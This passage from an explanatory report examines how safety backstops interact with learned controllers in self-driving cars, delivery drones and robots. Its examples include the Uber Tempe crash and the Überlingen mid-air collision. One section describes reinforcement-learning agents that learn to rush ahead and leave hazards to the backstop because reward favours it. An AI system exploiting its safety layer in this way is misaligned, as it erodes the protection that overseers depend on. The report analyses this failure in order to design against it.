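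The risk rises when both learned functions fail. Let p be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe plan, and q the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so when there is no backstop. Let r be the probability that the lane fault also disables the backstop. The table gives the probability of an unsafe plan when both functions are faulty. It uses invented values of 0.3 for p, 0.5 for q and 0.2 for r.

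| Design | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | p + q − pq | 65% |
| Backstop without lane information | p | 30% |
| Backstop with lane information | p + qr − pqr | 37% |

Using lane information raises the risk by 7 percentage points here, and the backstop still removes most of the risk it removed before. Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal, but its size depends on the values. If the car nearly always handles a lane fault safely, so that p is 0.01, the risk rises from 1% without lane information to about 11% with it.

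The guarantee fails if the backstop relies on upstream outputs. Suppose a preprocessing step that removes raindrops from the lidar data also deletes a pedestrian, so the learned detector misses the pedestrian. A backstop that reads the raw data still brakes, so the risk in the model is zero. If the backstop reads the cleaned data, the fault can disable it too, and the risk becomes qr, or 10% with the values above. In this case r would be close to 1, because the deleted points are missing from the data both layers read, and the risk would be close to 50%, as if there were no backstop.

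Bansal and colleagues also exclude downstream outputs, because these would create a loop that their model can't handle. Such outputs also look risky to use. The planner chooses a path based on what the detector found, so a backstop that treated the planned path as evidence of a clear road would repeat any mistake the detector made.

The zeros in this analysis are partly assumptions. The zero for Perception Simplex depends on the assumption that the backstop never fails inside its verified domain. If the backstop missed 1 obstacle in 100, the guaranteed zero would become 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%.

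The definition of an independent function also has a gap. It requires that no path of arrows connect lane detection with obstacle detection, but both may depend on a third function. A fault in that function can reach the backstop through the lane detector, and the definition rules out upstream functions because of the same kind of route. The simulated car gets both outputs from one neural network, TransFuser++. Bansal and colleagues state that the two are independent in this network, which may be true by their definition. But if the outputs share the network's early layers, one bad image can make both wrong. Suppose each function fails in 1 situation in 1,000. Both fail together in 1 situation in a million if the causes are unrelated, but in about 50 in a million if 5% of each function's failures come from shared causes.

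### What the simulations tested

The researchers imitated a missed obstacle in the CARLA simulator by recording the agent's commands on an empty road and replaying them after adding a parked obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations, always in clear daylight with no other traffic. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the agent without a backstop hit it every time, while both backstop designs stopped the car in time in every run.

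Synergistic Simplex brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. There were no collisions with any design, and lane information only made a difference when the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own.

| Design | Routes completed | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
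| Backstop without lane information | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Backstop with lane information | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Ten runs per design is a small sample, but the gap between 1 and 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent alone was faster partly because it exceeded the speed at which the backstop can guarantee a stop.

The experiment measured the benefit of lane information but not the harm from lane-detection errors, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was correct. They could have measured this harm by putting the obstacle in the car's own lane and shifting the lane estimate until the backstop placed the obstacle in the adjacent lane. The nuPlan runs described earlier tested only the opposite connection, from the backstop to the agent, so no test combined the two connections.

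Correct lane detection is one of three assumptions that matter outside the simulator. Bansal and colleagues defend it by arguing that a car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway, but steering can tolerate errors that the backstop can't. If the lane estimate jumps sideways by a metre for half a second, a planner that smooths its path may barely react, while a backstop could reclassify a stopped car as harmless. Snow, roadworks and junctions without markings make such errors more likely.

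The proof's second assumption is that no sensor fails. Leaving sensor faults to other methods keeps the proof manageable. But the agent in the simulator uses a camera and lidar, and the backstop uses lidar alone. If the lidar fails, the car loses its backstop just when the agent has only its camera. The proof therefore leaves out one of the most likely common causes of failure.

The third assumption, inherited from Perception Simplex, is that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues consider the guarantee to apply on motorways with separated directions. On a city street, the assumption matters more when the backstop uses lane information. Suppose a car travelling at 13 m/s needs 10.6 metres to brake, and the agent has missed a person standing in the next lane. If the person steps in front of the car when it is 8 metres away, it hits them at about 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), or slightly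 less because it had already released the accelerator. A backstop that ignored lanes could have stopped the car before it reached them.

### How developers separate their layers

Zoox describes an extra layer of collision checking beside its main driving software in an outline of its safety case. The checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned path is safe, and intervenes if it isn't. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), it can veto the main system's planned path.

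Zoox's separate Collision Avoidance System is partly learned. An undated job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes its perception as combining "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". The system processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors, bypassing the main system's preprocessing, but Zoox does not say whether it has any sensors of its own. The learned part may also share blind spots with the main system. If both train on recordings from the same fleet, both will have few examples of objects that are rare in Zoox's cities. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of shared error.

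The Next Web reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 after one of them failed to detect thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire. The article doesn't mention what the collision checker did. The checker may not have been triggered, because a car can drive through smoke without hitting anything. If both layers detect only solid obstacles, giving them separate perception won't protect the car against other dangers.

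Zoox adds the risks from its driving software, vehicle and operations into a single estimate of miles per collision, injury or death. As long as every kind of collision counts toward at least one of the three, the sum can't be lower than the true risk, even if the causes are related. Multiplying failure rates, by contrast, gives too low a result whenever failures tend to coincide. Zoox has not published its total, and its outline doesn't explain how much risk reduction it attributes to the collision checker.

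Mobileye's perception system has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. The company writes that the probability of the system missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes the camera channel as the backbone and the other as the backup. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the pair to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But a single accident, such as their owner falling into a swimming pool, could disable both phones.

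When two layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, which can greatly reduce the data needed to validate them. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that each separate channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of driving data for validation, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early. For example, if each channel misses a critical object in 1 hour out of 10,000, and the misses are independent, both channels miss one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

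If 1% of the camera channel's misses also affect radar and lidar, the joint failure comes about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if the channels were independent. This is hard to rule out with data. To show with 95% confidence that the radar and lidar channel fails in at most 1 in 10,000 camera failures, Mobileye would need to observe about 30,000 camera failures with no joint failure. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, that takes 300 million hours, about as much driving as the method was supposed to save. Mobileye would therefore need other evidence of independence, such as the different physics of the sensors or deliberate tests of both channels in bad conditions.

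Critics raised this objection early. One, quoted in an article on MacSurfer, said that somebody has to demonstrate such assumptions in practice and that some of them are almost certainly false. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, added in the same article that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail. The software that merges the two channels is another possible point of failure, because both depend on it.

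The rates of missed hazards and false alarms also depend on how the car resolves disagreements between the channels. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an object, it misses a hazard only if both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops the car. Two channels that each raise a false alarm once in 100 hours would together raise one about every 50 hours. If the car brakes only when both channels report an object, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel can cause a collision.

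Mobileye's fixed driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculate safe distances only for the objects that perception reports. If both perception channels miss a cyclist, the rules can't keep the car a safe distance from the cyclist.

NVIDIA says its parallel classical safety stack provides redundancy across "sensing, planning and execution", and describes the stack's perception and planning as safety-certified on its NVIDIA DRIVE AV product page. It doesn't specify in either place which sensors, power supplies or processors the two stacks share. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), an article on a minor technology site, reports that both ran on a single chip in a demonstration car. If so, a failure of that chip could stop both, unless another computer takes over. NVIDIA says the wider vehicle platform includes redundant hardware.

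RoboHorizon also reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path offered by the two stacks, which is usually the AI's. The component that picks the path is therefore as important as the classical stack. If it overestimates how safe the AI's path is, it can reject a correct alternative from the classical stack.

### Two drones that switched off their motors

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was 66 metres up, and the second, four minutes later, was at about 56 metres. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register that the drones had landed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause given by the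 US National Transportation Safety Board, which was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

Bloomberg reported that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar, and that the drones were flying in light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts include the software update, which explains why two drones failed within minutes of each other. Because they ran the same software, they were no more independent than two copies of the same sensor.

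The earlier model, the MK27, had a very different backup, two metal prongs called squat switches that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the drone registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected it. Amazon removed the switches when it designed the MK30, which drops packages from about 4 metres and no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

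Suppose each of the three sensors wrongly reports a landing in 1 flight out of 10,000. A drone that relies on one sensor then shuts down in mid-air at that same rate. With a two-out-of-three vote and independent failures, this happens in about 3 flights out of 100 million. Two of the sensors are identical switches, though, so mud or a bent frame might jam both. If 5% of one switch's failures also affect the other, the drone shuts down in mid-air in about 5 flights out of a million, which is still one-twentieth of the rate with one sensor.

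Switches that close only under the drone's weight would probably have stayed open at 66 metres and outvoted the lidar. Amazon rejects that conclusion. A spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Amazon also says it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause a crash. The US aviation regulator approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025. Amazon declined to explain how the new system works, so outsiders can't judge how independent the inputs are. A software update can't close a physical switch, but if one program processes all the new system's inputs, another faulty update could still affect them together.

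A backstop that cuts a drone's motors also needs certainty that the drone is on the ground, even though detecting a landing isn't collision avoidance. Amazon's backup action for other emergencies, the "safe contingent landing", depends on perception too. FLYING describes the MK30 switching to vertical flight and scanning its surroundings for a clear spot, in rare cases after several systems have failed. If perception is one of those systems, the drone may land on something it can't detect.

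A test of this function in February 2025 ended in a collision that substantially damaged the drone, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Amazon had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead. The landing worked nine months later in Waco, Texas, after an MK30 clipped an internet cable. The cable damaged the propellers, but the sensors that find a landing spot were presumably still working.

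## How can the learned agent and the backstop interfere with each other?

The agent and the backstop can each work as designed and still prevent collisions poorly together. The backstop changes the effect of the agent's commands, so it can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have succeeded. An agent that trains with a backstop can also learn to rely on it to handle dangerous situations.

### Correcting the command or the input

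In Zongo and Wei's drone simulation, a filter on the drones' commands did not measurably reduce near mid-air collisions. The drones fly along fixed routes that cross and merge, and each can change its speed by 2.57 m/s once a second. They all use the same policy (a network's learned rule for choosing commands), which was trained with accurate positions. Zongo and Wei also tried correcting the positions the agents receive.

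The satellite errors make neighbours look further away and less threatening than they are. Their size depends on a severity R between 0 and 1. At R = 1, they reach 60 metres in each direction and 2 m/s in speed. Both repairs assume a severity in advance and calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the reported positions. With an assumed severity of 0.7, the calculation places two drones up to 84 metres closer together than reported.

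In action filtering, the policy chooses a command based on the uncorrected positions, and a filter checks that command against a barrier function in the worst-case situation. If the command fails, the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes. In observation filtering, the policy receives the worst-case situation as its input, and the system executes whatever command the policy chooses.

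The table shows near mid-air collisions per episode with observation filtering at an assumed severity of 0.7.

| Real severity R | Uncorrected positions | Corrected positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The improvement under bad positioning is far too large to be chance, but the harm under accurate positioning is less certain. Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting, so the rise from 0.02 to 0.08 means about eight near mid-air collisions instead of about two. The increase is probably real, because the rate was also higher with the filter than without it when they assumed the highest severity. A drone that slows for a nonexistent conflict can get in the way of the drone behind it.

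The assumed severity therefore has to be roughly right. When it was set to 0.1, the correction was too small, and near mid-air collisions stayed frequent once R reached 0.25. A drone could switch the correction off whenever its receiver reports good accuracy, but the receiver may also report good accuracy when it is picking up fake satellite signals.

### Why filtering the commands did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute this to the policy planning many seconds ahead while the filter looks only one second ahead. For example, a drone might speed up to clear a crossing before another drone gets there. For the first few seconds this looks dangerous, because the two drones approach each other faster. A filter that looks one second ahead may cancel the acceleration, and the drones then reach the crossing at the same time.

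The barrier function in the simulation is

h = r² − D² − αrc

where r is the distance between two drones, D is the required 100 metres and c is the closing speed. The weight α, in seconds, sets how strongly the closing speed counts. A larger α makes the filter intervene earlier against fast-approaching traffic. If one-second interventions disrupt longer manoeuvres, a larger α should do more damage, and it did. With α at 20 seconds, the drones did worse than with no filter at all. Observation filtering gave similar results for every α from 1 to 20 seconds. This supports the explanation without proving it, since a large α also magnifies small errors in the measured speeds.

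The poor result also seems to conflict with the guarantee that h never becomes negative. The filter lets h fall by at most a fifth per second. The guarantee holds only if some command always passes the check, the real situation is no worse than the assumed one, and the filter correctly predicts h one second ahead. In the tests, some command nearly always passed. The filter also brought no gain even with an assumed severity of 1, which covered every error. The prediction is therefore the most likely cause, because it assumes that the neighbour keeps its speed.

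Suppose the positions are accurate, α is 5 seconds, and a drone at 30 m/s is 150 metres behind another at 20 m/s on the same route. Then h is 150² − 100² − 5 × 150 × 10, or 5,000, and the filter requires h to be at least 4,000 one second later. Holding speed would give 2,600, so the filter slows the rear drone, which it predicts will raise h to 5,030. But the front drone also slows, perhaps to avoid a third drone, so the closing speed stays at 10 m/s. The table shows the pair over three seconds.

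| Time | Lowest h allowed | Predicted h after slowing | Real h | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4,000 | 5,030 | 2,600 | 140 m |
| 2 s | 2,080 | 2,650 | 400 | 130 m |
| 3 s | 320 | 470 | −1,600 | 120 m |

The filter found a permitted command every time, and h still became negative. If the front drone continues to slow to its minimum speed of 7.5 m/s, the distance between the drones drops below 100 metres after another three seconds, even though the rear drone has been slowing as hard as it can the whole time.

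Zongo and Wei did not isolate this cause, which they could have done by making the neighbours hold their speed. A filter could instead assume that every neighbour may change speed at any moment, but it would then intervene earlier and more often, and disrupt more of the policy's manoeuvres.

Observation filtering can make a neighbour look closer, but this may not change the command of a policy that has never learned to slow down in that kind of encounter. Only action filtering constrains a policy that is itself wrong. Zongo and Wei acknowledge this, and add that a regulator who demands a formal guarantee might prefer action filtering despite its results in their simulation. The guarantee was of little use there, but it might be more useful with better predictions of the neighbours.

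Zongo and Wei's filter was also at a disadvantage because they added it to an already trained policy. They cite other work in which barrier functions performed well when trained together with the policy. The two repairs could also be combined, so that the policy receives corrected positions and an action filter intervenes only at the last moment, but Zongo and Wei tested them separately.

### Practising with the filter on

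If the interference arises because the agent never encountered the filter in training, one remedy is to train with the filter on. There are three common ways to handle an unsafe command during training. We can illustrate them with the robot from the earlier examples, which approaches a line at 2 m/s and must brake at 1 m/s² or harder to satisfy its filter.

| Method | If the agent wants to hold its speed | Effect on learning |
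|---|---|---|
| Replacing | The robot carries out the backup action and brakes fully | Holding speed and accelerating have the same result, so the agent can't learn which is worse |
| Projecting | The robot brakes at 1 m/s², the nearest safe command | Asking for too much costs little, because the correction is small |
| Masking | The agent has to choose from a list that leaves out unsafe commands | The agent learns nothing about the missing commands |

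Masking works best when there are few commands, since the software has to check each one before the agent chooses. The experiments described below use replacing or projecting, on different machines and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the three methods.

When the filter changes a command, developers also have to decide whether to record the original command or the executed one. Many learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow a command. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed command. Otherwise, in the robot example, the critic would learn to associate "hold speed" with the good result that braking produced.

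*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens after the filter has acted on its command. This is correct as long as the filter stays in place, because a command to "hold speed" near the point where the filter intervenes does lead to safe braking. If someone later removes the filter, the agent will still act as if that command leads to safe braking, which is now false and dangerous.

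Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can train this way without losing any reward in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes a command only if the command would take the machine out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The core of the argument is short:

1. Every agent that acts through the filter behaves safely, so it can't earn more than the best safe agent.
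2. The best safe agent issues only safe commands. The filter passes these unchanged, so this agent earns as much with the filter as without it.
3. The highest reward available with the filter is therefore the same as the highest reward available to any safe agent.

The second step fails when the filter is cautious, because such a filter rejects some safe commands too. The proof also assumes that the environment follows the same rules throughout, which is doubtful when the neighbours are learning as well. It does not cover how long the training takes.

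They tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal past four pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated the agent's command followed by a learned backup controller, and accepted the command only if the car could come to a safe stop. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. With either filter, the agents earned at least as much reward as agents trained without one. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned much faster, probably because it spent less time driving into the wall.

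### Removing the filter, or adding it late

Results look very different when the filter is removed after training. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) trained agents to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They call a command unrecoverable if the backup controller could no longer guarantee safety after it.

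During training, a backstop replaced each unrecoverable command from some agents, and only the replacement went into the training data. For the other agents, the unrecoverable command itself went into the data with a large penalty, and the backup controller then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, the researchers ran each agent without a backstop from the same 1,000 starting positions.

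The agents whose commands the backstop had replaced issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while the penalised agents never did. Replacing bad commands with random safe ones, instead of the backup controller's, also led to failure in every run.

The contrast is large, but it rests on only six trained agents, because each set of 1,000 runs tests one agent. Four failed and two succeeded. The result doesn't contradict the proof by Oh and colleagues, because their agents keep the filter they trained with. It does show that a good record with a backstop is no evidence that an agent is safe without one. That matters whenever the backstop can fail or a technician can switch it off.

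Adding a filter to an agent that trained without one causes other problems. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such agents kept trying the same unsafe command and the filter kept overriding it, which made the machine oscillate. Zongo and Wei also trained their policy without a filter and added one afterward.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the problem for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration shows an arm reaching straight for a cup, and the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid someone's hand. The arm is now in a position that no demonstration included, so the model has no example of how to continue. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the model learns to reach the cup from unusual positions.

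*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies for a competitive touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training. The agent can then learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. If engineers change the backstop, for example by widening its stopping zone, they may therefore have to retrain the agent.

The filter in that work is itself learned, as is the one in *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints. Such filters may work well, but as *FAITH* states explicitly, the theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to them because they only approximate the perfect filter.

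### Relying on interventions

An agent comes to rely on its backstop when interventions reduce its reward less than caution does. Suppose an agent loses one point for every second a delivery takes. Slowing down early near people adds two seconds, while rushing ahead until the backstop brakes adds only one. Training will push the agent toward rushing ahead, even though nobody intended this and the backstop works perfectly.

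Reliance can undo the benefit of having two layers. In the earlier example, the agent missed 1 hazard in 10,000 and the backstop 1 in 100, so about 1 hazard in a million got past both. If the agent learns to leave 5% of hazards to the backstop, the backstop's misses alone let through

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 500 in a million. The backstop is as good as before, and the two layers still share no parts.

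In the delivery example, a penalty of more than one point per intervention makes it worthwhile for the agent to slow down early. But with a penalty as large as 100 points, the agent would accept a detour of up to 100 seconds to avoid a single intervention, and it might hardly move in a crowded corridor.

The penalty also depends on how accurately the backstop detects obstacles. If the backstop brakes for shadows, the agent learns to avoid shadows. If the backstop can't detect glass doors, the agent isn't penalized for driving toward one until it hits the door.

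A separate penalty isn't always necessary. *FAITH* has no safety term in its task reward, and the agent adapts to the filter by training with it in place. This works when an intervention slows the task enough that the agent does better by avoiding it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected the path of a drifting car. At first the filter made large corrections, and episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later in training, the agent chose smoother paths that needed little correction. Fewer corrections are a good sign, but they don't show how the agent would drive without the filter.

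A developer can also let the agent learn from what the backstop does. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, built a four-legged robot that continues to learn while it walks through a forest. A non-learned controller takes over if an obstacle comes within 1.2 metres or if the robot's body is too high or too low. Their design, CogRun, combines three measures:

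- The agent loses reward for every step in which the backstop is in control.
- The robot stores the backstop's experience separately from the agent's, and each round of training uses some of both. Rare interventions therefore don't get lost among thousands of ordinary steps.
- Near the limits of the safe region, the robot mixes the agent's command with commands the backstop used in similar situations. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more the backstop's commands count.

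On 20 consecutive trips along a stony forest path, CogRun had no falls or collisions and completed 19 trips. Three earlier designs, which also pair a learning agent with a safety controller, fell or collided on 9 or 10 of their 20 trips. The difference is large and was measured on a real robot, but consecutive trips by one learning robot are not independent tests.

It is also unclear which measure helped. In a simulation with an off-road vehicle, choosing relevant memories and mixing the commands both increased the reward. Every version in that comparison kept the penalty for interventions, so it can't show what the penalty contributes. The penalty looks small. The agent loses 0.5 points for each step the backstop is active, but gains about 1.2 points per step by being 29 metres from the goal instead of 30. When the agent is far from the goal, a risky shortcut could still raise its total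 reward.

Another problem with learning from the backstop is that the more closely the agent imitates it in dangerous situations, the more likely both are to make the same mistake there. If the backstop tends to turn left on a slope where that is wrong, the agent will learn to turn left too.

### Retraining after a takeover

Phan and colleagues developed Neural Simplex because a conventional Simplex system does nothing to correct the agent after a takeover. It works like this:

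1. The decision module rejects an unrecoverable command and switches to the backup controller.
2. The command goes into the training data with a large penalty, although the machine never carries it out.
3. While the backup controller runs the machine, the agent continues to propose commands. Software simulates one step of each proposal to work out its reward.
4. A learning algorithm updates the agent with this data.
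5. The agent regains control when the machine is far enough from danger.

The main test used a simulated rover that drives to a target past 12 obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup controller takes over about 0.41 metres from an obstacle, and the agent regains control at 0.81 metres. The backup controller first stops the rover, then turns it in a random safe direction and drives on until there is enough room.

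In 10,000 runs, the backup controller took over 456 times, which produced about 71,000 updates to the agent. The researchers then compared versions of the agent without a backup controller from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates after initial training | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
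| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

The agent became safer at every stage, but at first it also ran out of time more often, perhaps because it learned to avoid obstacles before it learned efficient ways around them. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, because retraining concentrates on situations the rover gets into. However, the obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that layout.

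Retraining the agent doesn't affect the safety argument, which never depended on the agent, but it does invalidate earlier test results for the agent alone, because those tests were run on the old network.

Simulating the agent's proposals requires a good model of the machine. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours retraining the agent on the commands that the backup controller executed, which needs no simulation. In the pendulum experiment, agents that learned only from safe replacements failed every time, so this looks risky, but the later design keeps the data from the agent's original training and adds the backup controller's commands gradually. The agent therefore still learns from examples of its own behaviour, including bad ones if the original data contains them.

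### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental self-driving software, and Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking was turned off. Uber's software also had a rule that delayed emergency braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains both decisions.

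Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't predict where she was going. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent.

Uber was worried about violent braking for hazards that didn't exist, so the software then suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver during that second. Afterwards, it could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

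Besides the one-second wait, Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. Even if the software had started to brake at once, the car would have slowed by only about 13 km/h in 1.2 seconds under this limit, from 70 to 57 km/h.

The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), explained the lack of emergency braking as a way "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives two more specific reasons why Volvo's system was off. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Volvo and Uber therefore regarded the two systems as incompatible, and Volvo's switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

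That left the person in the driver's seat as the only backstop. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

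Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions the car missed the pedestrian, because it arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it was. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB also reports that the system handled pedestrians at speeds up to 69 km/h and could slow the car by at most 45 km/h. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so slowing to less than 16 km/h would have required a larger reduction than that. Even a reduction of 45 km/h would have made the impact much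 less severe.

The simulation also covered only Volvo's system, so it can't show what would have happened with both systems running. Uber had switched off Volvo's system because the two interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority when both command braking. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

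Uber also removed the one-second wait and allowed the braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about needless braking at the speed of the Tempe crash.

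## What happens when several protected machines meet?

Uber and Volvo could decide which of their systems had priority because both were in the same car. When two backstops are in different machines, perhaps from different makers, there may be no such decision. Each backstop then changes the situation the other is responding to. If two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude and both climb, they are still at the same altitude, even though each response was sensible on its own.

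### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS solves this problem with messages between the aircraft:

1. When one aircraft's TCAS decides that it needs to act, it picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, for example a climb.
2. It sends the other aircraft a matching restriction, in this case "do not pass above me".
3. The other TCAS can now only choose a descent.
4. Both repeat their messages until the aircraft are clear of each other.

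Two systems can also decide at almost the same moment and both choose to climb. The aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. This resolves the conflict because every address is unique and both systems apply the same rule, but the address doesn't indicate which aircraft is better placed to descend.

The arrangement works only when both aircraft have TCAS. If one has only a simple transponder, the crew with TCAS still receives an instruction, but the other crew does not and may do anything. The messages also coordinate only the computers. The pilots still have to carry out the instructions, and the air traffic controller receives no message.

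### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. The table combines this reconstruction with the timeline in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

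| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear the message |
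| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left.

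Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. In a simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft passed safely when both crews followed their first TCAS instructions. The BFU concludes that the controller's order, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet by the time they met, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed well below it.

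The controller was working alone at two workstations, with a delayed Airbus on a second radio frequency, so it would be too simple to call him careless. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the conflict and tried eleven times to call him. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

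The crews behaved differently because their airlines had trained them differently. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on US guidance, which was clear that pilots should follow TCAS. International rules warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction but also left pilots free to use their best judgement, so both crews could believe they were following the rules.

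This type of conflict was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS instructed the crew to climb, while a nearby DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS instruction. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, and nine people on board were seriously hurt. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described another case in which a controller's order contradicted a TCAS instruction, and it urged crews to follow TCAS. EUROCONTROL was still preparing the bulletin when the collision happened.

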